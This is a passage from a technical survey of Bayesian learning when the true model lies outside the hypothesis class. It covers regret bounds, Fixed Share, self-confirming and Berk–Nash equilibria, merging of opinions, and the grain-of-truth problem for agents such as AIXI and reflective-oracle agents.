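Jorma Rissanen established this rate in the 1980s. Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron later studied which prior minimizes the worst-case constant. For smooth classes it is Jeffreys' prior, as *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025) notes. This prior's density is higher where a small change in the parameters is easier to detect in the data. For a coin with bias $\theta$, the density is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$, which is highest near 0 and 1.

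Yuri Shtarkov found the forecaster with the lowest worst-case regret of any forecaster, Bayesian or not. It takes the highest probability that any hypothesis gives each sequence, then divides by the total over all sequences so that the results sum to one. The table compares this forecaster, on two coin flips, with a Bayesian mixture that has a uniform prior over the coin's bias.

| Sequence | Highest probability under any bias | Uniform mixture (regret) | Shtarkov (regret) |
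|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1 | 0.33 (1.10) | 0.40 (0.92) |
| Head, tail | 0.25 | 0.17 (0.41) | 0.10 (0.92) |
| Tail, head | 0.25 | 0.17 (0.41) | 0.10 (0.92) |
| Two tails | 1 | 0.33 (1.10) | 0.40 (0.92) |

Shtarkov's distribution has the same regret, 0.92, on every sequence, so no other distribution can have a lower worst-case regret. A distribution that gives one sequence more probability than Shtarkov's does must give another less, and its regret on that other sequence is above 0.92.

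Over 1,000 flips, the uniform mixture has a regret of 3.2 nats if heads and tails are equal, but 6.9 if every flip is heads. Jeffreys' prior narrows the range to between 3.7 and 4.0, and Shtarkov's forecaster has a regret of 3.7 for every sequence. Shtarkov's forecaster can be used only when the number of flips is known in advance, because its predictions depend on that number. After one head, it gives a second head a probability of 80 per cent if there are two flips in total, and 79.5 per cent if there are three.

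### The cost of learning within a wrong class

Shtarkov's forecaster guards against an adversary who can choose any sequence, and Jeffreys' prior is best when one of the hypotheses is true. Most real data fall between these cases. In *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*, Feder and Polyanskiy (2021) studied prediction when the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution that need not be in the hypothesis class.

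They compare three games. In each, the learner commits to a forecasting rule, and an opponent then picks the source of the data. The learner's regret is its expected log-loss minus that of the best hypothesis for that source. In the well-specified game, the opponent must pick one of the hypotheses, and the regret when both sides play optimally is $C_n$. In the misspecified game, the opponent may pick any distribution, the data are drawn independently from it, and the regret under optimal play is $F_n$. In the worst-case game, the opponent may pick any sequence, and the regret under optimal play is $\Gamma_n$. Each game gives the opponent more freedom than the one before, so $C_n \le F_n \le \Gamma_n$.

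Feder and Polyanskiy wanted to know whether $F_n$ lies nearer the bottom or the top of this range. They solved the case of Gaussian location models, in which each observation is an unknown point in $d$ dimensions plus standard normal noise, and the point lies in a bounded region $\Theta$. They found

$$C_n = \frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{n}{2\pi e} + \ln \mathrm{Vol}(\Theta) + o(1), \qquad F_n = C_n + o(1), \qquad \Gamma_n = C_n + \frac{d}{2} + o(1).$$

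For 1,000 observations in one dimension, with the unknown point between −1 and 1, the formulas give about 2.7 nats for the first two games and 3.2 for the third. The opponent gains almost nothing from being free to choose any distribution.

The extra half nat per dimension in the worst-case game comes from a stronger benchmark, the hypothesis that best fits the full data set, which is close to the sample mean. The other two games use the hypothesis that fits best on average, which must be chosen before the data arrive. With normal data, the sample mean fits the observed data better than the true mean does, by an average of half a nat per dimension.

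Jeffreys' prior, which is uniform in this model, gives a mixture that reaches $C_n$ when one of the hypotheses is true, but Feder and Polyanskiy found that it misses $F_n$ by a constant. In their one-dimensional counterexample, the hypotheses place the mean between $-b$ and $b$. The true distribution is chosen for a record of $n$ observations. It nearly always produces 0, but with probability $1/(4b^2n^2)$ it produces $2bn$ or $-2bn$. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, as the best-fit hypothesis assumes. In about one record out of $4b^2n$, one huge observation moves the sample mean to $2b$ or $-2b$, outside the range the hypotheses cover. The mixture can fit the sample mean only up to the edge of that range, so its average gain over the benchmark from fitting the data is three-eighths of a nat, compared with half a nat for normal data. Shtarkov's forecaster also misses $F_n$. Feder and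 Polyanskiy's own rule mixes a slightly adjusted version of Shtarkov's with a small weight on a distribution that allows any sample mean.

This defect adds only an eighth of a nat of loss over the entire record, which no practitioner would notice. The more useful finding is that misspecification barely changes the extra loss from having to learn which hypothesis is best. Feder and Polyanskiy give a reason that applies well beyond the normal distribution. When the opponent picks a source far from the class, the benchmark's loss also rises in proportion to $n$, so the opponent can add little regret. For any family of sources that is not too rich, $F_n$ is at most the well-specified regret of a slightly enlarged class, plus a vanishing error.

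A Bayesian agent mixes only its own hypotheses, so it can't use an enlarged class. In *Misspecified Universal Learning*, Vituri and Feder (2026) show that under this restriction, Jeffreys' prior is still the best choice in the limit for smooth parametric classes, and the worst-case regret exceeds the well-specified regret by no more than a constant. If the agent wrongly assumes that a coin's bias is between 25 and 75 per cent, they calculate that the constant is about 0.3 bits (0.2 nats). They also repeat Feder and Polyanskiy's infinite-dimensional counterexample. Its hypotheses vary in only one dimension, so the well-specified regret grows like $\ln n$, but the true means may vary slightly in all the other dimensions, which makes the regret grow like $(\ln n)^2$.

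Vituri and Feder's formulas also cover data with memory. For an agent that assumes a constant rate and uses Jeffreys' prior, the expected regret against the best rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{n}{2\pi} + \ln\pi - \frac{r}{2},$$

where $r$ is the true variance of the observed frequency divided by the variance that the model implies. If the model is correct, $r = 1$, and the regret over 1,000 days is 3.2 nats. For Markov rain with 70 and 20 per cent chances, $r = 3$ and the regret is only 2.2. However, the best constant rate itself loses 0.13 a day to someone who knows how the weather works, which comes to about 128 nats over the same period. Nearly all of the agent's excess loss comes from the missing hypothesis, and very little from having to find the best of those it has.

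Averaging over hypotheses matters for this result. A forecaster could instead predict each day with the single hypothesis that has fitted best so far. According to Feder and Polyanskiy, Peter Grünwald and Steven de Rooij showed in 2005 that for a broad family of one-parameter models, such a forecaster's regret after $n$ observations grows like $\tfrac{c}{2}\ln n$, where $c$ is the true variance divided by the variance under the best-fit hypothesis. If the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is 3, then $c = 9$, and the leading term over 1,000 observations is 31 nats, compared with 3.5 for a mixture. Grünwald and Wojciech Kotłowski later found the same growth for any method that predicts with one member of the class at a time.

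### Arbitrary classes

These results depend on the class being smooth or small. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, asked how well a mixture can predict over a class with no structure. He defined a forecaster's loss as its average KL divergence from the truth over a long record, and took the worst case over the class. The minimax loss is the lowest worst-case loss that any forecaster can achieve. He proved that if the truth is in the class, some mixture of countably many members always attains the minimax loss.

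One of his examples has a class containing every infinite sequence of zeros and ones in which a third of the symbols are ones in the long run. Each hypothesis predicts one such sequence with certainty. A forecaster who gives a one-third chance of a one at every step has a log-loss of 0.64 nats per symbol, and no forecaster can do better in the worst case. A countable mixture of the hypotheses can match this, even though each hypothesis is completely certain and the mixture must omit nearly all of the sequences. There are only finitely many possible beginnings of any given length, so a countable selection can include a sequence that agrees with the true one up to any chosen point. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, adds a bound for finite records. For any forecaster, some mixture over the class has an expected loss over $n$ symbols that is at most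 about $8\log n$ higher, whichever member of the class is true.

If the truth may lie outside the class, there may be a forecaster that predicts as well as the best hypothesis in the long run, even though no weighted average of the hypotheses does. Ryabko describes an earlier theorem of his, which constructs a class and a forecaster whose average regret against that class vanishes for every source of data. But for every Bayesian mixture over the same class, there is some source on which the average regret stays above a fixed positive constant.

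This is consistent with the central bound. In a countable class, each hypothesis can have a positive weight $w$, and $\ln(1/w)/n$ then goes to zero as $n$ grows. Ryabko's class must therefore be uncountable. In such a class, the total weight $w$ near a good hypothesis can shrink exponentially as the record grows and finer differences become detectable, so $\ln(1/w)$ grows in proportion to $n$.

Ryabko concludes that a modeller should prefer a class large enough to contain the truth, even if the best achievable error over that class is well above zero. The modeller can represent parts of the process they don't understand as arbitrary sequences, which a forecaster handles by giving every outcome equal probability. This advice is hard to follow for an agent whose world is too complex for it to model, and the theorem guarantees that a good mixture exists but doesn't give a way to compute it.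 It is also unclear how often the bad case arises in practice. Ryabko knows of no general test for whether a given class allows a successful mixture, only of particular safe cases such as countable classes and certain parametric families.

He also considers the weaker assumption that at least one hypothesis in the class has an average error that goes to zero, though it may never be exactly true. The average error of some mixture over the class then also goes to zero.

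### When the best hypothesis changes

Matching the best single hypothesis is a weak guarantee if different hypotheses are best at different times. Suppose a town has 100 days with a 20 per cent chance of rain, followed by a long wet season with an 80 per cent chance. The agent has its usual three hypotheses, and it rains on 20 of the first 100 days and 80 of the next 100. Over these 200 days, the best single hypothesis is a 50 per cent chance of rain, which has a log-loss of 138.6, and the agent has a log-loss of 139.7. A forecaster who used the right hypothesis in each season would have had a log-loss of 100.1.

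The posterior shifts slowly because it already reflects so much past evidence. The agent keeps forecasting about 20 per cent through the first month of the wet season, then moves to 50 per cent. The 80 per cent hypothesis doesn't gain the most posterior weight until about 330 days into the season.

Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published a simple remedy, called Fixed Share, in the 1990s. After each Bayesian update, every hypothesis gives up a small fraction $\alpha$ of its weight, and the algorithm divides the total equally among all $k$ hypotheses:

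$$w_{\text{new}}(\nu) = (1-\alpha)\,w(\nu \mid e) + \frac{\alpha}{k}.$$

No weight can then fall below $\alpha/k$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and three hypotheses, the weight of the 80 per cent hypothesis is always at least 1/300, and it becomes the largest about a week into the wet season.

*Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) shows that Fixed Share is itself a Bayesian mixture, over sequences of hypotheses. One hypothesis in this larger class is "20 per cent for 100 days, then 80 per cent". Its prior weight $w$ is the product of a third for the first choice, 0.99 for each of the 198 days without a switch, and 0.01 times a third for the switch. The central bound still applies, with $\ln(1/w) = 8.8$, so the agent's log-loss over the 200 days is at most 109 nats, about 30 less than that of the ordinary mixture.

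In a stable climate, however, sharing can add as much as 0.01 nats a day to the agent's log loss for as long as the agent runs. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives the ordinary mixture. The guarantee is best when $\alpha$ matches the true rate of switching, which the agent seldom knows in advance.

A test on hard-drive failures suggests that $\alpha$ need not be chosen precisely. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) uses records published by Backblaze, a cloud-storage company, to compare ways of combining forecasts of how many drives of each model will fail. The ordinary Bayesian mixture finished about 3 log units behind the best single forecaster, almost exactly the limit set by the central bound. Fixed Share beat that forecaster at every $\alpha$ above a small minimum, by 394 to 420 log units on quarterly forecasts and 518 to 527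 on yearly ones. Always following the forecaster with the best record so far did worse than the best single forecaster, by 58 log units on quarterly forecasts and 408 on yearly ones. The results come from one company's drives, but Fixed Share's lead over the best single forecaster was more than a hundred times the ordinary mixture's regret.

Switching between hypotheses helps only to the extent that one of them, or a quick alternation between them, fits each stretch of data, because switching adds no new hypotheses to the class.

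### Other losses and untried actions

The central bound concerns log-loss, but an agent usually cares about a different loss. This matters little if the class contains the truth. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* uses the fact that, for losses between 0 and 1, half the squared difference between the agent's expected loss and that of someone who knows the truth is at most the KL divergence between the true distribution and the agent's forecast. As the forecasts approach the truth, the agent's decisions therefore become nearly as good as fully informed ones. When the class omits the truth, the KL divergence generally stays above zero, so the argument no longer shows that the agent's decisions will be good.

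Some other losses have their own bounds. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) notes that squared error, like log-loss, has the property that makes a constant bound possible, while absolute error lacks it. To get the bound for squared error, an agent has to reweight its hypotheses by their squared errors instead of using Bayes' rule.

The two commuters who try to avoid each other show that an agent can have almost as low a log-loss as its best hypothesis and still fail at its task. Each commuter's total log-loss always stays within 1.10 nats of that of the best hypothesis, which gives each route a 50 per cent chance, yet they meet every morning. If one had always taken the tunnel while the other made the same alternating choices, they would have met only every other day.

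The bound also covers only the observations the agent makes. The log-loss counts only the hypotheses' forecasts of what follows the chosen action, so an agent can have an excellent score and still be badly wrong about the actions it doesn't take. The agent that always plays the left slot machine has zero log-loss regret, because its two hypotheses differ only about the right machine, but it misses out on 0.3 coins a pull.

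## Learning from data that one's own actions produce (1973–1993)

A shopkeeper finds out how many people will buy at a price only by charging it, so the shopkeeper's beliefs affect what data come in. A weather forecaster doesn't have this problem, because predictions don't affect the weather. Economists reached the problem by asking when a market can be in equilibrium even though the people in it can learn.

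In his inaugural lecture at Cambridge, *On the notion of equilibrium in economics*, Hahn (1973) proposed that an economy is in equilibrium when what people observe no longer leads them to change their theories or behaviour, whether or not those theories are true. Kenneth Arrow and Jerry Green, in an unpublished paper of the same year, asked when such a state exists and whether people who start with other beliefs would reach it by learning. They required the outcomes people get to have the same distribution as the outcomes they expect, not just the same average. Alan Kirman (1975) then studied firms that hold false theories of their market.

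An example in the spirit of Kirman's work shows how firms can keep believing a false theory. Two firms sell similar goods and have no costs. Each firm's sales are 20 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, but each believes that its sales depend only on its own price. Suppose both charge 4, so that each sells 16. A firm that believes its sales are 32 minus four times its price expects to sell 16 and calculates that no other price would earn more, so it has no reason to change its price or its theory. Yet it would earn 72 instead of 64 by charging 6 while its rival stayed at 4. The firms could also settle at a price of 8, with each selling 12 and believing that its sales are 24 minus 1.5 times its price. Kirman found that where the firms settle can depend on where they start.

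Esponda and Pouzo note in their survey that this early work made no systematic use of Berk's theorem, which was then less than ten years old. The work therefore lacked a general account of which false theory a learner would end up with.

### Options that nobody tries

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1991; published in *Econometrica* in 1993) later gave Hahn's idea a precise form in game theory. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the course of play. Beliefs about moves that nobody makes may be false. Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, is stricter because it requires each strategy to be a best response to what the others would really do.

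The definition also applies to one person in an unknown environment. Suppose a driver can take a highway, which always takes 30 minutes, or a back road that she has never tried. The back road always takes 20 minutes, but she gives this only a 10 per cent chance and thinks it otherwise always takes 40. She therefore expects it to take 38 minutes, 8 more than the highway. She also sees a 10 per cent chance that trying it once would save her 10 minutes on every later trip, an average saving of 1 minute a trip.

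She should try the back road if she values all her trips equally and expects to make more than eight after the trial. But if she values each trip at less than eight-ninths of the one before, she will never try it, and her confidence in it will stay at 10 per cent. She is right about the highway and her choice is optimal given her beliefs, yet she loses 10 minutes on every trip. Economists had known since Michael Rothschild's work on price-setting in the 1970s that a rational learner may stop experimenting too early in this way.

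Several people can hold false beliefs that contradict one another. Suppose two business partners, Ann and Bob, each earn 1 by carrying on as they are. Either can call in an arbitrator, who will award 3 to one of them and nothing to the other. Ann is sure that the arbitrator would favour Bob, and Bob is sure that the arbitrator would favour Ann, so neither calls and they never learn how the arbitrator would rule. If the arbitrator would rule for Ann with probability $p$, whoever called, then arbitration is worth $3p$ to her and $3(1-p)$ to him. At least one of these is 1.5 or more, so at least one partner would gain by calling. Carrying on without arbitration is therefore a self-confirming equilibrium, but it can't be a Nash equilibrium.

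This can happen without misspecification. The driver's hypotheses include the truth, as the slot-machine player's did, and taking the back road once, for example because the highway was closed, would correct her belief for good.

### A price that never settles

Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, describes a seller who repeatedly tries every option and still doesn't learn. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a version with simple numbers.

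The seller has no costs and charges either 2 or 10 in each period. Average sales are 34 at a price of 2 and 2 at a price of 10, with a standard deviation of 1 at both prices. Average revenue is therefore 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. The seller knows the standard deviation and believes that average sales at price $p$ are $\alpha - \beta p$, but its prior covers only values of $\alpha$ from 33 to 40 and of $\beta$ from 3 to 3.5. The line through both true averages has $\alpha = 42$ and $\beta = 4$, which are outside these ranges.

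Suppose the seller charged 2 in every period from some date on. By Berk's theorem, its belief would concentrate on the lines that best predict sales at that price. In the class, only the line with $\alpha = 40$ and $\beta = 3$ predicts sales of 34 at that price. That line also predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100. The seller would then expect 32 more in revenue from the high price and would switch to it.

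Suppose the seller charged 10 from some date on. The lines that correctly predict sales of 2 at that price have $\beta$ between 3.1 and 3.5, and $\alpha = 2 + 10\beta$. At a price of 2, they predict sales between 26.8 and 30, and so revenue between 53.6 and 60. That is far more than the 20 the seller earns by charging 10, so it would switch back to 2, and the price of 10 cannot last either.

A seller that plans ahead still switches between the two prices. After a long run at 2, it is almost certain of a single line, so it sees little left to learn and prefers 10. After a long run at 10, it expects more immediate revenue from 2, and trying 2 would also be informative.

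To find how often the seller charges each price, let $\sigma$ be the long-run share of periods at a price of 10. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 is half the squared difference between their means. The best-fit line therefore minimizes

$$\frac{1-\sigma}{2}\,\bigl(34 - \alpha + 2\beta\bigr)^2 + \frac{\sigma}{2}\,\bigl(2 - \alpha + 10\beta\bigr)^2.$$

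When $\sigma$ is small, the best $\alpha$ is at its upper limit of 40. Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero then gives

$$\beta = \frac{3 + 92\sigma}{1 + 24\sigma}.$$

If this line made one price look strictly better, the seller would eventually charge only that price, which cannot last. The predicted revenue must therefore be the same at both prices, so $2(\alpha - 2\beta) = 10(\alpha - 10\beta)$, which simplifies to $\alpha = 12\beta$. With $\alpha = 40$, this gives $\beta = 10/3$, and solving for $\sigma$ gives 1/36.

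| Share of periods at price 10 | Best-fit line | Predicted revenue at 2 | Predicted revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | α = 40, β = 3 | 68 | 100 |
| 1/100 | α = 40, β = 3.16 | 67.4 | 83.9 |
| 1/36 | α = 40, β = 3.33 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 1/10 | α = 40, β = 3.5 | 66 | 50 |
| 1/2 | α = 39, β = 3.5 | 64 | 40 |
| 1 | α from 33 to 37, β from 3.1 to 3.5 | 53.6 to 60 | 20 |
| *True averages* | *α = 42, β = 4* | *68* | *20* |

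The high price looks better when the share is below 1/36, so the seller charges it more often, and the low price looks better when the share is above 1/36. The seller alternates between the prices as its belief crosses the point of indifference, rather than randomizing. Economists proved only decades later that the frequencies in such problems settle. The 1/36 share is an example of what Esponda and Pouzo call a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which behaviour is optimal under the hypotheses that best fit the data it produces.

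There are 35 periods at the low price for each one at the high price because, at that ratio, the effects of the prediction errors on the believed slope cancel. At the point of indifference, the line predicts sales of 33.33 at a price of 2, which is 0.67 too low, and of 6.67 at a price of 10, which is 4.67 too high. The error at the high price is seven times as large, and a change in the slope moves the prediction there five times as far. Each period at 10 therefore has 35 times the effect on the believed slope of a period at 2, in the opposite direction.

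The seller's average revenue is (35 × 68 + 20)/36, or 66.67 a period. Always charging 2 would earn 68, so the seller loses 1.33 a period, about 2 per cent. Its actual average revenue is exactly what its line predicts for either price, because the best-fit slope makes the errors in predicted revenue cancel. The seller therefore could not detect a problem from its total revenue.

The seller's sales at each price would show that its belief is wrong. After 3,600 periods, the seller has charged 10 about 100 times, and its average sales at that price are probably within 0.2 of the true figure of 2. Its line predicts 6.67, which is more than 40 standard errors away. Unlike the driver, who had no evidence about the back road, the seller has overwhelming evidence against its belief but no hypothesis that fits better.

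Forced experiments would correct the driver's beliefs but not the seller's. If the seller had to charge 10 in one period out of every 100 and 2 in the rest, it would come to expect revenue of 83.9 from the high price, more than four times what that price earns. If it had to charge each price half the time, it would rank the two correctly but still misjudge the revenue from both. Esponda and Pouzo stress that a misspecified agent's beliefs can depend on its own actions even when it never stops experimenting.

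Enlarging the class solves the seller's problem. Nyarko found that when the model is correctly specified, the price converges to the one that earns the most. In the smaller class, the sales at 2 and at 10 require different lines, and during a long run at 2 the low-price sales gradually outweigh the others. Suppose instead that $\alpha$ can be as high as 42 and $\beta$ as high as 4. A single line then fits the sales at both prices, so a long run at 2 no longer undoes what the seller learned at 10. Even with the larger class, the seller may never learn the true slope. If it keeps charging 2, it can't tell the true line from one with $\alpha = 41$ and $\beta = 3.5$, since both predict sales of 34. The mistake is harmless here, because the low price earns more under either line.

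### The convergence results before Nyarko

Economists had good reason to expect a Bayesian agent's behaviour to settle down. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied an agent that may give up reward now for information it can use later. Under general conditions, its beliefs converge, though not always to the truth. Kiefer and Nyarko (1989), in *Optimal Control of an Unknown Linear Process with Learning*, showed that both beliefs and actions converge when the unknown process is linear, for example when sales fall in a straight line as the price rises.

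Doob's general argument that beliefs converge gives no guarantee when the prior leaves out the truth. In Berk's earlier coin example, beliefs never settle, but only because two hypotheses tie exactly. The seller's cycle does not depend on a tie. Each mix of the two prices has a single best-fit line, and the seller's own choices keep moving that line. After a long run at either price, the other looks better by at least 32, so slightly different numbers would produce the same cycle. Thirty years later, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) wrote that little was still known about when beliefs converge in this kind of learning.

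Cycles are still possible in some cases when the class contains the truth. Jin (2026) points out in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* that Easley and Kiefer's result allows exceptions whose total prior weight is zero, and shows that cycles can persist in such cases. They can arise when several explanations fit the data from one action equally well but disagree about other actions. Roughly, Bayes' rule then favours the explanation with the most neighbours that fit almost as well.

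In Jin's main example, a worker can explain a poor career by supposing that she has no ability, in which case her circumstances don't matter, or that she has one particular level of ability that her circumstances exactly cancel out. Both explanations fit perfectly, but the second requires two coincidences rather than one, so she comes to blame her ability. If an agent can also act, each action may lead it to favour an explanation under which a different action is best, and it may then never settle on one.

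## Attempts to build a class that contains the truth (1993–2026)

Nyarko's seller would have settled on the better price if its prior had covered a slightly wider range of lines. Game theorists, and later computer scientists, tried to generalize this remedy by looking for a class large enough to contain any environment an agent meets. The main difficulty was predicting another learner, which neither of the two commuters had managed to do.

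### Merging of opinions

This work rests on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Let $\mu$ be the true distribution over infinite records and $\xi$ the agent's mixture. The theorem assumes *absolute continuity*, which means that any event with probability zero under $\xi$ also has probability zero under $\mu$. The agent may think the truth very unlikely, but it can't rule out anything that might really happen. The two distributions then *merge*. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains that this means the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero, with probability one under $\mu$. These events include ones about the whole future, such as rain on infinitely many days, so merging is stronger than forecasting tomorrow well.

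A grain of truth, meaning a prior weight $w > 0$ on the true environment $\mu$, is enough to ensure that $\xi(A)$ is zero only if $\mu(A)$ is, because $\xi(A) \ge w\,\mu(A)$ for every event $A$.

The proof follows the ratio $Z_n = \mu(x_{1:n})/\xi(x_{1:n})$. When $\mu$ is one of the hypotheses, this is its posterior weight divided by its prior weight. For the agent with three equally weighted hypotheses about rain, in a town where the 80 per cent hypothesis is true, the ratio starts at 1, stands at 1.35 after two wet days and a dry one, and approaches 3 as the posterior weight approaches 1. Under the agent's own probabilities the ratio is a martingale, so it converges to some $Z_\infty$, which is positive with probability one under $\mu$. The gap between the two forecasts after $n$ observations is

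$$d_n = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\xi\bigl[\,|Z_\infty - Z_n| \;\big|\; x_{1:n}\bigr]}{2 Z_n},$$

so it vanishes as the ratio settles.

Absolute continuity can fail even when the agent learns well. If a coin has a 65 per cent chance of heads and the agent starts with a smooth prior over every bias, its forecast of the next flip approaches 65 per cent. But however many flips it sees, it gives probability zero to the event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 65 per cent, although that event is certain. *Compatible Measures and Merging* shows that a mixture spread around the truth is enough for a weaker kind of merging, in which forecasts of the near future become accurate at nearly all dates.

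### Players with a grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) applied merging to players who repeatedly play the same game with each other. Each player knows their own payoffs, has a prior over the others' strategies, and maximizes expected payoff over the whole series. A strategy specifies how to respond to every possible history, so it can itself involve learning. If each prior contains a grain of truth, the players come to predict the course of play accurately. Play then comes to resemble an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by switching strategy. The players may still hold false beliefs about moves that nobody makes, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

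*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gives a small class of strategies that contains the best response to each of its members. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The class contains the strategies "cooperate until round $t$, or until the other defects, and defect from then on", for every $t$, and the strategy that never defects first. A player facing one of these wants to defect just before the opponent does, so the best response is also in the class. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or both defecting from some round on.

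The construction fails if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who has defected may want to try cooperating again, in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, but no strategy in the class does that.

### Prediction against optimization

In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) showed that in many repeated games, if players optimize against beliefs that are diverse in a certain sense, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain they would not play.

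Nachbar (1996), in a working paper with the same title, illustrates the conflict with matching pennies. Carol and Dan each show heads or tails. Carol wins a penny from Dan if the coins match and loses one to him if they differ. Suppose each gives equal weight to three strategies for the other: toss a fair coin every round, always show heads, and always show tails.

None of the three is a good reply, because each has an expected gain of zero against these beliefs. Carol does better to copy Dan's first coin in every later round. This always wins if he never changes, which she thinks has a two-thirds chance, so she expects to gain about 0.67 pennies a round. By the same reasoning, Dan shows the opposite of Carol's first coin in every later round. Both are indifferent in the first round, so suppose both show heads.

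| Round | Carol shows | Dan shows | Carol's forecast that Dan shows heads | Dan's forecast that Carol shows heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Heads | Tails | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Heads | Tails | 0.50 | 0.94 |

After round 2, Carol has seen both sides of Dan's coin, so fair tossing is the only hypothesis left. She thinks both sides are equally good and keeps showing heads. Dan shows tails forever and wins every time, but Carol goes on expecting to break even because her hypothesis class never included his real strategy, which is to do the opposite of her first move.

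Adding it to the class would only recreate the problem. If the class allows Carol a deterministic strategy $s$, a few extra lines turn a program for $s$ into a program $s'$ that works out what $s$ will do and shows the opposite. A class that allowed $s$ but not $s'$ would be oddly selective, and Nachbar excludes such classes with conditions he calls neutrality. But if Carol can learn to predict anything in the class, including $s'$, then $s$ can't be optimal for her. If she played $s$ against $s'$, she would learn to predict that she would lose every round, when tossing a coin would break even. The same holds for strategies that randomize, because a random strategy is optimal only if every deterministic strategy it might produce is also optimal, and neutrality requires the class to contain at least one of those.

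Adding more complicated strategies to the class therefore makes the best response even more complicated. A class of all possible strategies contains every best response, but no agent can learn to predict all of its members. For any forecasting rule, some opponent shows heads when the rule gives heads a probability of one half or less, and tails otherwise, so the forecast is wrong by at least one half in every round.

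*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended the impossibility to a larger set of games. Its result requires that players be able to learn any strategy in the class. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) argues that convergence requires only that they can learn optimal play, and shows that this weaker requirement is consistent in an important group of games, including ones where players want to coordinate. Matching pennies is a harder case because each player gains by being unpredictable.

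*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) dropped all restrictions on the prior. In its version of matching pennies, a small random amount shifts each payoff once, before play starts. The players know how these amounts are distributed, but each sees only their own. Suppose Dan cares only about the current round, and the record of play leads him to forecast heads with probability 0.127. He is willing to randomize only if his payoffs make heads and tails exactly equally good given that forecast. There are only countably many finite records, so he could ever make only countably many forecasts. His payoffs are drawn from a continuum, so the probability that any of these forecasts makes him indifferent is zero.

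Both players therefore always show a definite side. A good forecaster would give that side a high probability. If both forecast well, Carol shows the same side as Dan while Dan shows the opposite side from Carol, which is impossible. Foster and Young use a longer argument, which also covers players who plan ahead, to prove that with probability one at least one player never learns to predict. This holds for every prior and even for non-Bayesian learning rules, but it assumes exact rationality. A player who sometimes chose a slightly worse option could randomize without being indifferent.

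### Why AIXI leaves out its equals

The universal mixture, the Bayes mixture over all computable environments, seems to solve this problem. Its class contains every opponent whose strategy a computer program could carry out, however long the opponent's memory. AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter developed in the early 2000s, uses this mixture to choose its actions.

No program can compute the mixture's forecasts. If one could, a slightly longer program could compute each forecast and then output whichever symbol had the lower probability. That longer program would itself be a computable environment, with some positive prior weight $w$. The mixture would lose at least 0.69 nats at every step in this environment, so its total loss would grow without limit, which contradicts the central bound of $\ln(1/w)$ on that total.

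AIXI's choices depend on these forecasts and aren't computable either. Two AIXI agents playing matching pennies are therefore outside each other's class. They might still play well, but neither the prediction bound nor the merging theorem guarantees it. Enlarging the class to include AIXI doesn't solve the problem, because the mixture over the larger class is typically harder to compute than anything in it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* describes this as the usual situation, in which a Bayesian agent has to be more powerful than its environment.

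### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduces an oracle that lets agents of equal power reason about one another. An *oracle* is an imaginary component that programs can query while they run. Each query to this oracle specifies a program, an input and a threshold $p$. The specified program may toss coins and query the same oracle. The oracle must return 1 if the program outputs 1 on that input with probability above $p$, and 0 if that probability is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may return either value or choose at random.

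A program can query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns 1 with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ is below one half, then $1-q$ is above it, and the rules require $q$ to be 1. If $q$ is above one half, they require it to be 0. Only $q = 1/2$ is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the oracle is allowed to randomize. Carol and Dan reach equilibrium in matching pennies in the same way, by each tossing a fair coin. *Reflective Oracles* proves that some oracle is consistent for all queries at once.

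*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* builds a class from such an oracle in three steps.

1. A program can find the output probabilities of any other program by trying one threshold after another and halving the interval each time. Some programs never finish, which leaves part of the probability unassigned. The oracle assigns it to 0 or 1, and does so consistently for every program that asks. Each program with access to the oracle then defines a proper environment, and the class consists of all these environments.
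2. A program with the oracle can compute the Bayes mixture over this class, so the mixture belongs to the class.
3. Such a program can also choose the best action. Suppose heads has an expected value of 0.7 and tails 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2, or 0.65, and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. An ordinary program that could only approximate the two values might compute for ever if they were equal. The oracle returns an answer even then, and either action is optimal in a tie.

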